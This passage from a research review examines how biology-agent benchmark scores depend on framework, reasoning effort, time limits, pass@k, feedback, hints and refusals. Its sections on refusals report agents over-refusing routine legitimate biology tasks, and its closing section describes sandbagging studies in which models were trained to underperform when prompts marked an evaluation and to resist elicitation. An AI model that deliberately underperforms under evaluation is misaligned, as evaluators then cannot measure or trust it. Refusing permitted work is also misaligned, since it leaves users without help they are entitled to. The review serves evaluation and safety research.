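All three frameworks are fairly simple by Biomni's standards, so the results support the conclusion for the strongest models. But they also show that a simple framework has to suit the model. A tester who used only Codex CLI would have concluded that Qwen3-Coder could do none of this work. The nine models averaged 66% in Codex CLI and 77% in OpenCode, but 83% if each model is given the better of the two. (The last figure is probably somewhat too high, because it picks the better of two noisy results.)

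Zhang and colleagues' "interaction residual" measures how well a particular model and framework suit each other. They apply it to the share of runs that finish properly, but it works for any score. If $v_{m,h}$ is the score of model $m$ in framework $h$, and a dot marks an average over models or frameworks, the residual is

$$\Delta_{m,h}=v_{m,h}-v_{m,\cdot}-v_{\cdot,h}+v_{\cdot,\cdot}.$$

In the table, the four scores for Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax M2.1 average 62.7%. Gemini's scores average 82.3%, and the two models' scores in Codex CLI average 54.5%. Gemini scored 96.6% in Codex CLI, about 22 points higher than expected from these averages if the model and the framework affected the score separately. In a much larger experiment outside biology, with 52,168 runs, Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of frameworks changed with the model and the benchmark. A tester therefore cannot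 find the best framework for one model by looking up which did best for another.

The completion rates are also a weak measure of accuracy, because the grader, a language model, prioritized finished steps over correct numbers. The tasks had to run in under four hours with 48 GB of memory, so they were much smaller than most of those in BixBench3. A basic framework might be enough for them but still fail on an analysis that takes a day.

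### Recent models in general-purpose frameworks

OmicsBench has longer tasks and was run on newer models. Shaked and Nagisetty ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode and in their makers' own frameworks, Claude Code and Codex. Each model's two scores were within 0.02 of each other. Because only these two models ran in more than one framework, they draw no conclusion about framework effects. Still, the results show no sign that OpenCode under-elicited either model.

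LatchBio compared 508 pairs of Opus 5 runs, one in Claude Code and the other in a simpler framework called Pi. In 87% of pairs, both runs were right or both were wrong. In the other 13%, each framework had the correct run about half the time. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 3 points, so neither framework was much better overall. But Opus 5 wrote nearly three times as much reasoning in Claude Code, and its runs there cost about four times as much.

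The extra reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. One task asked how many subtypes of a certain immune cell were present. In Pi, the agent accepted its first grouping and answered four. In Claude Code, it tested how stable the groups were, found that one was an artefact, and gave the correct answer of two. Another task asked how specific a marker gene was. Both runs calculated about 19%, which was correct, but in Claude Code the agent decided that contamination had distorted the data and answered 85%.

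LatchBio does not report how often two runs in the same framework give different results, so the 13% does not show that each framework solves tasks the other cannot.

Results from programming are similar. On the 53 software tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in a small generic framework. Their makers' frameworks gave no advantage, with Sol scoring 73.6% in Codex and Opus 5 scoring 69.8% in Claude Code. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) varied the tools while keeping the model and framework fixed. Pass rates differed by less than three points, probably because an agent with a command line can do almost anything that specialised tools can.

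Weaker models may still benefit from more convenient tools. Xu and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3Coder-30B separate tools for searching, viewing and editing files, although it could already do all three from the command line. Its chance of solving a problem in all five attempts rose from 4.6% to 10.6%.

None of these comparisons includes a framework like LatchBio's own, which Workman and colleagues found raised Opus 4.5's score by 23 points, so newer models could still gain a similar amount from one. The results of long analyses also depend on how the framework shortens the conversation, and the published BixBench3 scores were all produced with one method of shortening it.

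### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two frameworks uses the same model version, tasks, tools and budget for both, and repeats the runs. Zhang and colleagues gave every framework the same tool permissions, resource limits and stopping conditions, but kept each framework's own prompts, memory and agent loop, which the test was meant to compare.

Matching budgets across frameworks is hard because two frameworks with the same time limit can differ fourfold in cost, as Claude Code and Pi did. Which one scores higher may then depend on whether the tester matches time or cost. Reasoning effort and retries also have to match, since either can raise a score by itself. Matching the tools can also remove the advantage that a framework like Biomni was built to provide, so a tester can add a third condition in which the basic framework gets Biomni's tools. If it then does as well as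 Biomni, the tools explain the gain and the planner adds little.

The number of runs needed depends on how often the two frameworks disagree. For $n$ independent pairs of pass-or-fail runs, of which a share $d$ disagree, the 95% margin of error on the difference in pass rates is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

when the frameworks are about equally good. With LatchBio's 13% disagreement, 508 pairs give a margin of 3 points, but a benchmark of 20 such tasks, run once in each framework, would give 16. Repeating each task helps, though less than adding new ones, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Repeats also show how often a framework disagrees with itself, which is the missing baseline in LatchBio's comparison.

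## How time, tokens, repeated attempts and feedback affect the score

After fixing the model, tools and framework, a tester still has to choose a reasoning setting, a time limit, a number of attempts and how much feedback the agent gets after a failed attempt. A user with money and patience can be generous with all of these, so a test with tighter limits may understate what the agent would achieve for that user.

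### Reasoning effort and tokens

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, so higher effort normally uses more tokens. GeneBench-Pro, the set of 129 simulated problems from June 2026, gives the clearest evidence of its effect on biology tasks, because Li and Ho ran the same models on the same problems at several settings. The table shows pass rates for three versions of GPT-5.6, with average tokens per attempt in brackets.

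| Effort | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% (1,000) | 1.0% (900) | 3.7% (1,400) |
| Low | 2.3% (3,600) | 6.5% (5,500) | 14.4% (5,600) |
| Medium | 4.7% (15,600) | 13.6% (15,900) | 22.5% (14,400) |
| High | 8.0% (32,300) | 16.2% (22,200) | 24.4% (19,500) |
| Extra high | 10.8% (53,100) | 18.8% (31,100) | 26.8% (25,700) |
| Maximum | 16.5% (118,200) | 23.3% (54,300) | 28.7% (33,200) |

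Pass rates at neighbouring settings often differ by less than the margin of error (the 95% interval for Sol's 28.7% runs from 22.5% to 35.1%). But the pass rate rose at every step for all six OpenAI models that Li and Ho tested this way, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

Sol's score rose by about 5 points with each doubling of its tokens, near both the bottom and the top of the range. It was still rising at the highest setting, so Sol may score higher than 28.7% with more tokens.

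Claude Opus 4.8 passed 4.3% of attempts at both low and medium effort, and 16.0% at maximum effort. A tester who stopped at medium would have recorded just over a quarter of the maximum-effort score and ranked the model below Gemini 3.5 Flash, which passed 8.1% at its high setting.

Testers do not always use the highest effort setting. In OmicsBench, Shaked and Nagisetty set effort to "high" wherever the model allowed it, while BixBench3 ran Claude Opus 5 and Sol at maximum. On GeneBench-Pro, Sol scored 4.3 points lower at "high" than at maximum, and Opus 4.8 scored 7.0 points lower. The effort setting may also have made the OmicsBench scores too low, although its tasks and grading differ from those of GeneBench-Pro.

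Most users with a serious problem would choose the highest setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) puts the cost of running a model at several dollars per problem. The expert reviewers estimated that a person would need 20 to 40 hours per problem, which would cost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI also has a Pro mode, in which Sol scored 31.5%, compared with 28.7% at maximum effort in the ordinary mode. The 2.8-point difference could be due to chance. Pro mode helped other models more. For example, GPT-5.5 rose from 12.0% to 20.5%. Li and Ho had no comparable token counts for Pro mode, so these results don't show how much extra computation the gains required.

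### Why the biggest spenders did not score highest

Koch and colleagues found that the best scores on BixBench3 came at intermediate levels of spending, which seems to contradict the idea that spending more improves scores. Models that scored at least 0.40 averaged between 28 and 179 million tokens per task, while the others averaged between 8 and 285 million. The average attempt used 102 million tokens, took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The largest figures for any attempt were 1.07 billion tokens, 24 hours and $525.

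Koch and colleagues conclude that greater spending did not lead to better performance. This finding is useful for choosing a model, since picking the most expensive one would have wasted money. But every model ran at its maximum effort under the same limits, so the finding does not show whether a larger budget would have helped any particular model.

The time and tokens an agent uses depend partly on how well its work is going. A weak agent that repeats a failing command for hours uses many tokens and scores badly, and its weakness causes both. A strong agent may finish the same task quickly. Comparing the two shows how the agents differ but gives little evidence about the effect of the budget.

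Every model in the GeneBench-Pro table improved as it used more tokens, but a comparison across models can suggest that tokens lower the score. In the bottom row, Luna used the most tokens and passed the fewest problems, while Sol used the fewest and passed the most. Similarly, OpenAI reports that Sol solved nearly six times as many problems as GPT-5.2 with about two thirds of the tokens, but this comparison measures progress between models.

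Cost is an even poorer measure of effort than token count, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Koch and colleagues sent GLM 5.2's requests through several providers, so only 40% of its input qualified for the lower price, compared with 96% for the other models. GLM 5.2 therefore cost more per task than its work alone would explain.

To measure how the token budget affects the score, a tester has to run the same model on the same tasks under several limits, such as 25, 50 and 100 million tokens. Comparing a single model's shorter and longer runs doesn't isolate this effect, because harder tasks tend to take longer and fail more often.

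One set of runs can give a score for every hourly time limit if evaluators copy the agent's output folder every hour and grade each copy. This method would slightly understate scores at short limits, because an agent told it had only two hours might skip some checks and write its files sooner.

Raising a limit changes only the runs that would have reached it. If an agent submits its files after three hours, raising the limit from 24 hours to 48 has no effect. To get the agent to use more time, the tester would have to prompt it to keep checking its work.

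### Clock time

An agent can take a long time on a task while using few tokens. For example, the model writes almost nothing while a program spends three hours matching reads to a genome. The time taken also depends on how fast the machine runs and how fast the provider serves the model.

A time limit can change the ranking of two equally accurate agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 decisions taken from real laboratory records. (LabBench, from the company Gamow Labs, is a different benchmark from LAB-Bench2.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus 5.5 took 35. A ten-minute limit would have cut off Opus 5.5 on at least half the tasks, and a tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that it was worse at planning experiments.

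Whether that limit would be reasonable depends on the user. Reilly and colleagues point out that each laboratory experiment takes weeks, so a biologist planning one could easily wait another half hour for the agent's advice.

Shaked and Nagisetty say that OmicsBench's 30-minute limit is far longer than a typical subtask takes, so an agent that runs out of time was probably working unproductively. That is plausible for their small data sets, but the same limit would make many BixBench3 tasks impossible.

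Longer time limits may also add little. Koch and colleagues note that on PaperBench, where agents had up to 36 hours to reproduce machine-learning papers, performance mostly stopped improving after the first hour. Nobody has published similar data on how scores change over time for BixBench3, where programs can take hours to run even when the agent makes no mistakes.

### Repeated attempts

A user can also run the agent several times on the same task. The usual measure of what this adds is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. To estimate it, a tester makes $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the successes, $c$:

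$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, and the tester wants to estimate pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78.

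A more obvious method is to take the observed success rate of 20% and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. This method gives too low a result on average, because an observed rate that is too low reduces the result more than an equally large error in the other direction increases it.

For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates pass@k for each task and averages the results. Calculating it from the average pass rate instead can greatly overestimate the score. Sol passed 28.7% of its attempts on GeneBench-Pro at maximum effort. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 97% of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved 54.3%, because its successes were concentrated on certain problems.

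Two configurations should be compared at the same number of attempts. Li and Ho gave Sol five attempts per problem in Pro mode, and it solved 44.2% of the problems at least once. In the ordinary mode, it had ten attempts per problem and solved 54.3%. Applying the formula to the published spread of pass rates gives the ordinary mode a pass@5 of roughly 46% to 49%. Pro mode may therefore have made Sol more consistent on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. This reading is tentative because the difference amounts to only a few problems.

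Claude Opus 4.6's successes on BioMysteryBench were less repeatable when no human expert had solved the question. Anthropic reports that, among questions the model solved at least once, it succeeded in only one or two of five attempts on 44% of those no expert had solved, compared with 9% of the others. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 56% and 9%.

On the 23 questions that no expert solved, Opus 4.6 had an average pass rate of 23.5%. The published percentages are consistent with it solving nine of these questions at least once, which makes its pass@5 about 39%. For a question solved in one of five attempts, the pass@k formula gives a pass@1 of 0.2, a pass@3 of 0.6 and a pass@5 of 1. The pass@5 only restates that one of the five attempts succeeded, and another five attempts might all fail.

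An agent that fails a question five times may still be able to answer it. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail five times in a row 59% of the time and ten times in a row 35% of the time.

### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k reflects performance a user can benefit from only if a person or program can recognise a correct answer. When one of five answers is correct, the grader can identify it using the answer key. A user who can't recognise it has five different answers and no way to choose between them.

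Programmers can often check an answer easily by running the code. Biologists can also check some answers easily. If an agent names a virus in a patient's sample, a laboratory test can confirm or rule it out. But a wrong estimate on a GeneBench-Pro question looks as plausible as a right one, and checking it properly could mean repeating much of the analysis. If an agent proposes a gene as a drug target, checking the proposal may take months of experiments.

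An imperfect check helps less as the task gets harder. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $s$ the chance that the check accepts a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the attempts are independent and the user keeps trying until the check accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose the check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent is right 20% of the time, 69% of accepted answers are right. If the agent is right only 2% of the time, this falls to 16%.

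A user who cannot check the answers can run several attempts and take the most common one. Mirror Physics gained 2.8 points on BixBench-Verified-50 with a vote over five runs. Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, so it fails when attempts share a mistake. In one LabBench task, all five agents chose the same wrong laboratory conditions, and a vote among them would have made the error look more certain.

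The right value of $k$ therefore depends on the user as well as the model. Pass@10 is relevant for a funded team that can test ten candidate answers in the laboratory, but a student who can afford only one experiment is limited to pass@1 or a vote among the model's answers. Anyone who reports pass@10 in a risk assessment should state who could check the answers and at what cost.

A laboratory that wants to run an agent unattended needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed on every attempt. If the agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts, the estimated chance that $k$ attempts all succeed is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. An agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts has an estimated pass@5 of 1, but the estimated chance that five attempts all succeed is only 22%.

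### Telling the agent that it failed

OmicsBench's retries raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13. They differ from the separate attempts described so far because the agent has information from the previous try, namely that its answer failed.

Most answers that failed at first still did not reach the threshold of 0.7 after retries. Excluding closed-choice subtasks, 15 to 24% of subtasks reached it on the first attempt and 22 to 34% within the three attempts allowed. The ends of these ranges suggest that roughly one in ten of the subtasks that failed at first reached the threshold on a retry. The first retry helped more than the second.

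The gain in the average score also overstates the value of feedback, because agents with feedback got more attempts and the benchmark recorded the best one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three independent attempts is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If an agent's scores on the same subtask had a standard deviation of 0.12, three attempts without feedback would raise the recorded score by about 0.10. Retries within one session probably vary less than independent attempts, so the effect of repetition could be smaller.

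Shaked and Nagisetty suggest giving agents the same number of retries without telling them whether they had failed, to separate the effect of retrying from the effect of knowing that an attempt failed. They also suggest feedback that points to the faulty step without revealing what a passing answer looks like. This would be closer to what a supervisor does, and might help more than just being told that something is wrong.

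When an agent's best answer is not its last, the benchmark restores the files from the best attempt before the next subtask. This protects later steps from a revision that made things worse. A biologist could not reproduce this part of the setup either, because it requires knowing the score of each attempt.

### Returning error messages

An agent can get some kinds of feedback without an answer key. In the robot task of *ABC-Bench*, an agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA using a standard procedure. The agent can test the program in a simulator before submitting it to an automatic grader.

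The researchers also tested o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, on the task with a real robot. A human assistant loaded each program without changing it. If the program produced an error, the assistant gave the model the exact message and asked for a revision. Most of the errors were wrong names for laboratory plates or wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently corrected them in one revision. DNA sequencing confirmed that all three laboratory runs succeeded.

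*ABC-Bench* reports a higher success rate in the laboratory than in simulation. The paper suggests that the model did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas the laboratory procedure required it to continue until the program ran without errors. If so, the simulated test under-elicited the model. A framework could automatically run every program in the simulator and return the errors to the model, and a user could do the same by copying and pasting.

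Three runs are too few to establish this, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. Several other conditions changed too. The laboratory used a different model of robot, and o4-mini-high received photographs of the equipment, the manufacturer's instructions and a list of what was in each container. The simulated test gives partial credit for meeting separate criteria, while the laboratory test was graded on whether the DNA was assembled correctly. Running the original simulated task with and without returned error messages would isolate the effect of the messages.

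Feedback also matters when agents are compared with humans. Nine experts attempted the robot task and averaged 0.20, below every agent in the main test. They had up to five hours and received no early feedback. The paper suggests that feedback on their first tasks would have led some of them to spend more time checking their later work. A tester who adds error messages for the agent should offer them to the human experts too.

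### Hints

LabBench, published in September 2026, includes a small experiment with hints, which give the agent some guidance before it answers. In each task, the agent receives the records that a laboratory had at some point in a project and must say what to do next. The grader then applies 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

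Reilly and colleagues picked out five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. For each, they added to the task one sentence that pointed to evidence GPT-6 Astra already had, without stating the answer. Astra then got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

In one task, four treatments killed cells. One of them quickly set off a strong inflammatory signal, but no experiment had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to test this but ranked it second. With the hint "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

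The hints, rather than luck, almost certainly made the difference, although each hinted task ran only once. Even if Astra had a one-in-five chance of getting each decision right on a second try without help, it would get all five right only about once in 3,000 times.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. They say that the hints added no biology and only redirected attention. The company has an interest in this result because it sells this kind of data and wanted to show that its hard criteria could be met.

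The conclusion is convincing for the task about dying cells, because Astra needed to know how to design the experiment and the hint only stated a general principle that a scientist might apply to any project. But the task also tested the ranking, and an agent choosing between two leading candidates needs very little help to switch from one to the other.

Another hint gave away more of the answer. The agents had to choose between two ways of cutting DNA into fragments, using charts of the fragment sizes. They all picked the chart with the larger typical size and overlooked a broad tail of improperly cut pieces. The hint told Astra to judge each chart by its whole size distribution, and knowing which part of a chart matters is much of the expertise the task required. Astra's score rose only from 35% to 40%, about one criterion, so it apparently corrected this decision but did little else better.

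GeneBench-Pro offers separate evidence that models can fail to use relevant information they have. Li and Ho compared transcripts from GPT-5.5 and Sol and found that GPT-5.5 often noticed a problem in the data but did not adjust the rest of its analysis. In one problem, an agent had to estimate the amount of a protein from six fragments, two of which gave results that conflicted with the others. GPT-5.5 corrected several measurement errors but then averaged all six fragments, while Sol left out the conflicting two. A reminder to act on every warning sign might have helped GPT-5.5, though nobody tested this.

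Whether a hint reveals an agent's ability or supplies the answer depends partly on who could have written it. An experienced biologist might tell an agent to put the test of causation first without knowing the result, so a realistic setup for that user can include the hint. A novice probably could not write it. No real user's setup would include a hint written by comparing the agent's mistake with the answer key, because a user who could write it would already know what the agent had missed.

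Testers can check how much a hint gives away by adding the same sentence to all 20 tasks, including those the agent already got right. If scores rise generally, the sentence is a better prompt, and any user could adopt it. If it helps on one task and causes new errors on others, it was probably steering the agent towards a particular answer. Testers can also give the hint to a much weaker model. If that model gets the decision right too, the success is probably due mostly to the hint.

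## Refusals and deliberate underperformance

An agent can score zero on a biology task that it never attempted. Suppose the task is to analyse RNA from cells infected with a virus. The model provider's content filter may end the run because of the virus's name. The model may decline the task. Or it may do the analysis less well than it could and submit a poor list of pathways. A grader that checks only the output files records a failure in all three cases.

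Testers can usually identify a filter block from the record of the run, because each provider returns a characteristic message or code. When a model itself refuses, it normally explains why in its own words, so testers have a language model read the transcript to find refusals. Deliberately poor work comes with no such message or explanation and can look exactly like an unintentional mistake.

Models sometimes give a partial answer instead of refusing or fully attempting a task. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) found that nine of 18 frontier models hedged on the riskiest prompts but still gave part of the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "safely completing" unsafe requests, which generally means helping only with the safe part. An automatic grader would probably mark the missing parts of such answers as errors.

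### How often agents refuse

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents refuse legitimate work. Experts wrote 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research and 46 fictional "Red-Team" tasks that conceal a biological hazard. One Routine task resembles research on antivenoms, so its text mentions a toxin. The researchers ran each of 16 model-framework pairs three times on every task. The pairs refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every pair refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks.

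Most refusals came from filters that acted before the agent had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of Routine attempts and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of the requests that reached it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 only to judge whether it should accept Routine tasks, it declined 20% of them. A survey of what a model considers acceptable would therefore be a poor guide to how often it refuses in practice.

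Pairs that refused many Routine tasks also refused many Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mostly to a request's wording. Their conclusion fits the higher refusal rate on Routine tasks, which are full of words like "pathogen" that the experts avoided in the Red-Team tasks. About 10% of runs left no usable record and were counted as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be slightly higher.

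A refusal gives no evidence about whether the agent could have done the task, even when there is a good reason to refuse. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every Routine task, and a developer may have good reasons to refuse work that a journal would publish.

A filter that checks every turn is more likely to interrupt a longer task. If it wrongly stops the run on one turn in a thousand, an agent that needs 695 turns, the average on BixBench3, has only a 50% chance of reaching the end.

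Weidener and colleagues compared 19 models on 141 questions about protein design. The questions came in 47 sets of three closely matched versions, one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one about a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled microbe. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. The provider was a strong predictor of refusal, and 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the route by which users reach the model rather than the model itself. Their study used single questions, but they also cite a test of agents on protein design in which three of six models refused every task.

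In *ABC-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of one dual-use task, and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. The benchmark reports a refusal-corrected score, which is the success rate among the attempts a model did not refuse, so a model that refused every sample has no such score. It flags the score as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the samples, and adds a stronger warning at 90%.

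Refusals can also depend on the tools. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, which compared tasks with and without code, observed refusals that occurred only when the model had a tool interface. If a tester counts these refusals as failures, part of the drop in the score will look like an inability to program. The paper also notes that standard multiple-choice tests do not separate refusals from lack of ability. A model that refuses 40% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right scores 48%, the same as a model that tries every question and gets 48% right.

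Refusal rates can go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of prompts it should refuse rose by almost 30% within three months because Google added a filter. LatchBio found that the version of Grok 4.6 then available did better on BioSecBench-Refusal than versions it had tested earlier under the same name. Testers should therefore record the date and access route as well as the model's name.

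### How the counting rule changes the ranking

*BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect scores. In its 111 tasks, agents interpret experimental data on viruses, bacteria and toxins. The researchers ran 22 configurations three times on each task and calculated two scores. The endpoint pass rate is the share of correct runs after refusals are excluded. The overall pass rate is the share of correct runs among all runs, so a refusal counts as a failure. Both scores count runs that time out or end in an error as failures.

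| Configuration | Refused | Endpoint pass rate | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 17% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Pi | 31% | 45% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 in Grok Build | 0.6% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Pi | 35% | 38% | 25% |

Opus 5 had the highest endpoint pass rate of the 22 configurations, at 50.3%. Grok 4.6 had the highest overall pass rate, which counts refusals as failures, at 44.1% compared with 42.3% for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 in Pi fell from third place on the endpoint rate to eleventh on the overall rate. The overall rate was 7 points lower than the endpoint rate on average, and up to 14 points lower.

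The endpoint pass rate is an average over tasks, and each task has equal weight even if the agent answered it in only one of three runs. This is why the reported rate for Opus 5 is 50.3%, although the published figures imply that it was correct in 141 of the 276 runs it did not refuse, or 51.1%. The average excludes any task that the agent refused all three times, because that task has no endpoint rate.

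In one category of 13 tasks, Opus 4.8 had similar overall pass rates in two frameworks, 38% in Pi and 36% in Claude Code. Its endpoint pass rates, which count only answered runs, were 100% and 58%, so the framework effect looks much larger. In Pi, the agent answered only about 15 of 39 runs, all correctly. According to Wang and colleagues, the runs it refused in Pi included tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code.

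Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in this test were filter blocks, while Grok's nine refusals in 1,332 runs all came from the model itself. Filters sometimes blocked a single tool call without ending the run, which Wang and colleagues did not count as a refusal because the agent could still answer. If the agent then answered wrongly because it lacked the tool's result, the run would count as an ordinary failure in both scores.

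Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard for Anthropic's benchmark of the same name, counts tasks blocked by biology filters as failures. Its top five models are within two points of each other, so a small difference in how many tasks are blocked could change their order.

### Bounds on the score without refusals

A tester who knows how often the agent refused can calculate the lowest and highest scores it could have had without refusals. Let $r$ be the share of attempts that ended in a refusal, $s$ the success rate among the others, and $u$ the unknown success rate the agent would have had on the refused attempts. Its success rate without refusals is

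$$(1-r)s+ru.$$

Since $u$ must be between 0 and 1, the result lies between

$$(1-r)s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-r)s+r.$$

If the agent refuses half the attempts and succeeds in 60% of the rest, its success rate without safeguards is bounded by 0.30 and 0.80. The lower bound counts refusals as failures and the upper bound counts them as successes, so the gap always equals the refusal rate, $r$. These bounds assume that the answered attempts would have had the same results without safeguards, which may not be true if the model hedged.

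The refusal-corrected score in this example is 0.60. It equals the score the agent would have had without refusals only if $u=s$, meaning that the refused tasks are as hard for the agent as the ones it answered. If the agent would have succeeded in only 20% of the refused attempts, the score without refusals would be 0.40.

The refused tasks may be harder than the others. In the Opus 4.8 example, the agent failed some of them when it did attempt them. But a filter triggered by certain words can also block an easy textbook analysis. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusals distort the comparison and that testers cannot simply correct for this, because the size and direction of the effect differ between configurations.

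For Opus 5 in Claude Code, the bounds are 42% and 59%. Grok 4.6 refused only two runs, so its bounds are 44% and 45%. Even if Grok had passed both of those runs, Opus 5 would have needed to pass only 8 of its 57 refused runs to match it. That is 14%, far below Opus 5's success rate on the other runs, so Opus 5 would probably have scored higher than Grok if neither had refused. The evidence is not strong, though, because with 111 tasks each score also has a margin of error of at least 5 points.

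Testers can narrow the bounds by checking how models that seldom refuse performed on the same tasks. Suppose those models pass 40% of the tasks that the agent answered but only 20% of the tasks it refused. If the agent's pass rate would also be half as high on the refused tasks, $u$ is 0.30 and the estimate becomes 0.45. This method works only if the same tasks are hard for different models.

A laboratory that will use the agent through the public service needs the score that counts refusals as failures, because it has to do every blocked analysis some other way. The score without refusals is the relevant one for a risk assessment that considers someone stealing the model and running it without filters.

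### Testing a version that does not refuse

The best way to find $u$ is to run the refused tasks on a version of the model that will attempt them. A developer can switch off its filters, but a model's tendency to refuse comes from training. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse.

Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. That version fell well short of the ability needed, while the fully trained model refused. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the model was unable or only unwilling. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 without safeguards, but the two were comparable with safeguards on, so testing only with safeguards would have missed the improvement. Neither example is from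 biology, but the same problem arises wherever a model refuses part of a test.

Outside evaluators often cannot test a version of a model that carries out dangerous requests, because such a version is itself dangerous to share. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, but only a small number of trusted partners can use it. An evaluator who has only Fable 5 may be left with very wide bounds on the model's ability at the tasks that matter most for a risk assessment. Open-weight models are different because anyone with the files can retrain them not to refuse.

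A helpful-only version may still not show everything the model can do. Its training differs from the released model's, which could change its abilities as well as its willingness. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against open refusals could teach a model to do poor work instead.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. It might do this to avoid extra safeguards or retraining, or because a dishonest developer trained it to fool evaluators. Nobody knows what an ordinary model might be hiding, so researchers study models trained to hide a known ability, such as the password-locked models mentioned earlier.

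Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged by imitating a much weaker model on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, spent mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three normal models and named a sandbagging model as the only one fit for release. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it still classified only two correctly.

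Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying the sandbaggers. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models, while training against refusals and training on examples from other tests did not work. But training on correct examples from the test sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a problem for testers who want to know whether a model can be trusted, but it matters less if they only want to measure capability, because the higher score is more informative whatever caused the lower one.

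*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a biology agent. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, to do badly on multiple-choice biosecurity questions whenever the prompt marked them as an evaluation. The model had a simulated web search tool and underperformed by making vague searches. They then tried to restore its performance with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of a model's many attempts earn a reward. The model improved on unmarked questions but got worse on marked ones. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, and on marked questions this model avoided the useful searches.

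Supervised training, which shows the model examples of correct behaviour, raised accuracy on the marked questions from 80% to 98% in only ten steps. A control model that had not learned to hide anything also scored 98%.

Jang and colleagues could also detect the underperformance. They showed another language model only the agent's actions, and it reliably distinguished the underperforming agent from smaller models that were actually weak. The team trying to detect sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues' experiment found it much harder, probably because the sandbagging models had learned to copy a weak model's actual answers instead of following a recognisable strategy.

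Testers who can access a model's internal activity can also try to recover hidden abilities by changing that activity while the model runs. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) did this with three small models in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. One such method worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. Outside evaluators rarely have this kind of access to commercial models.

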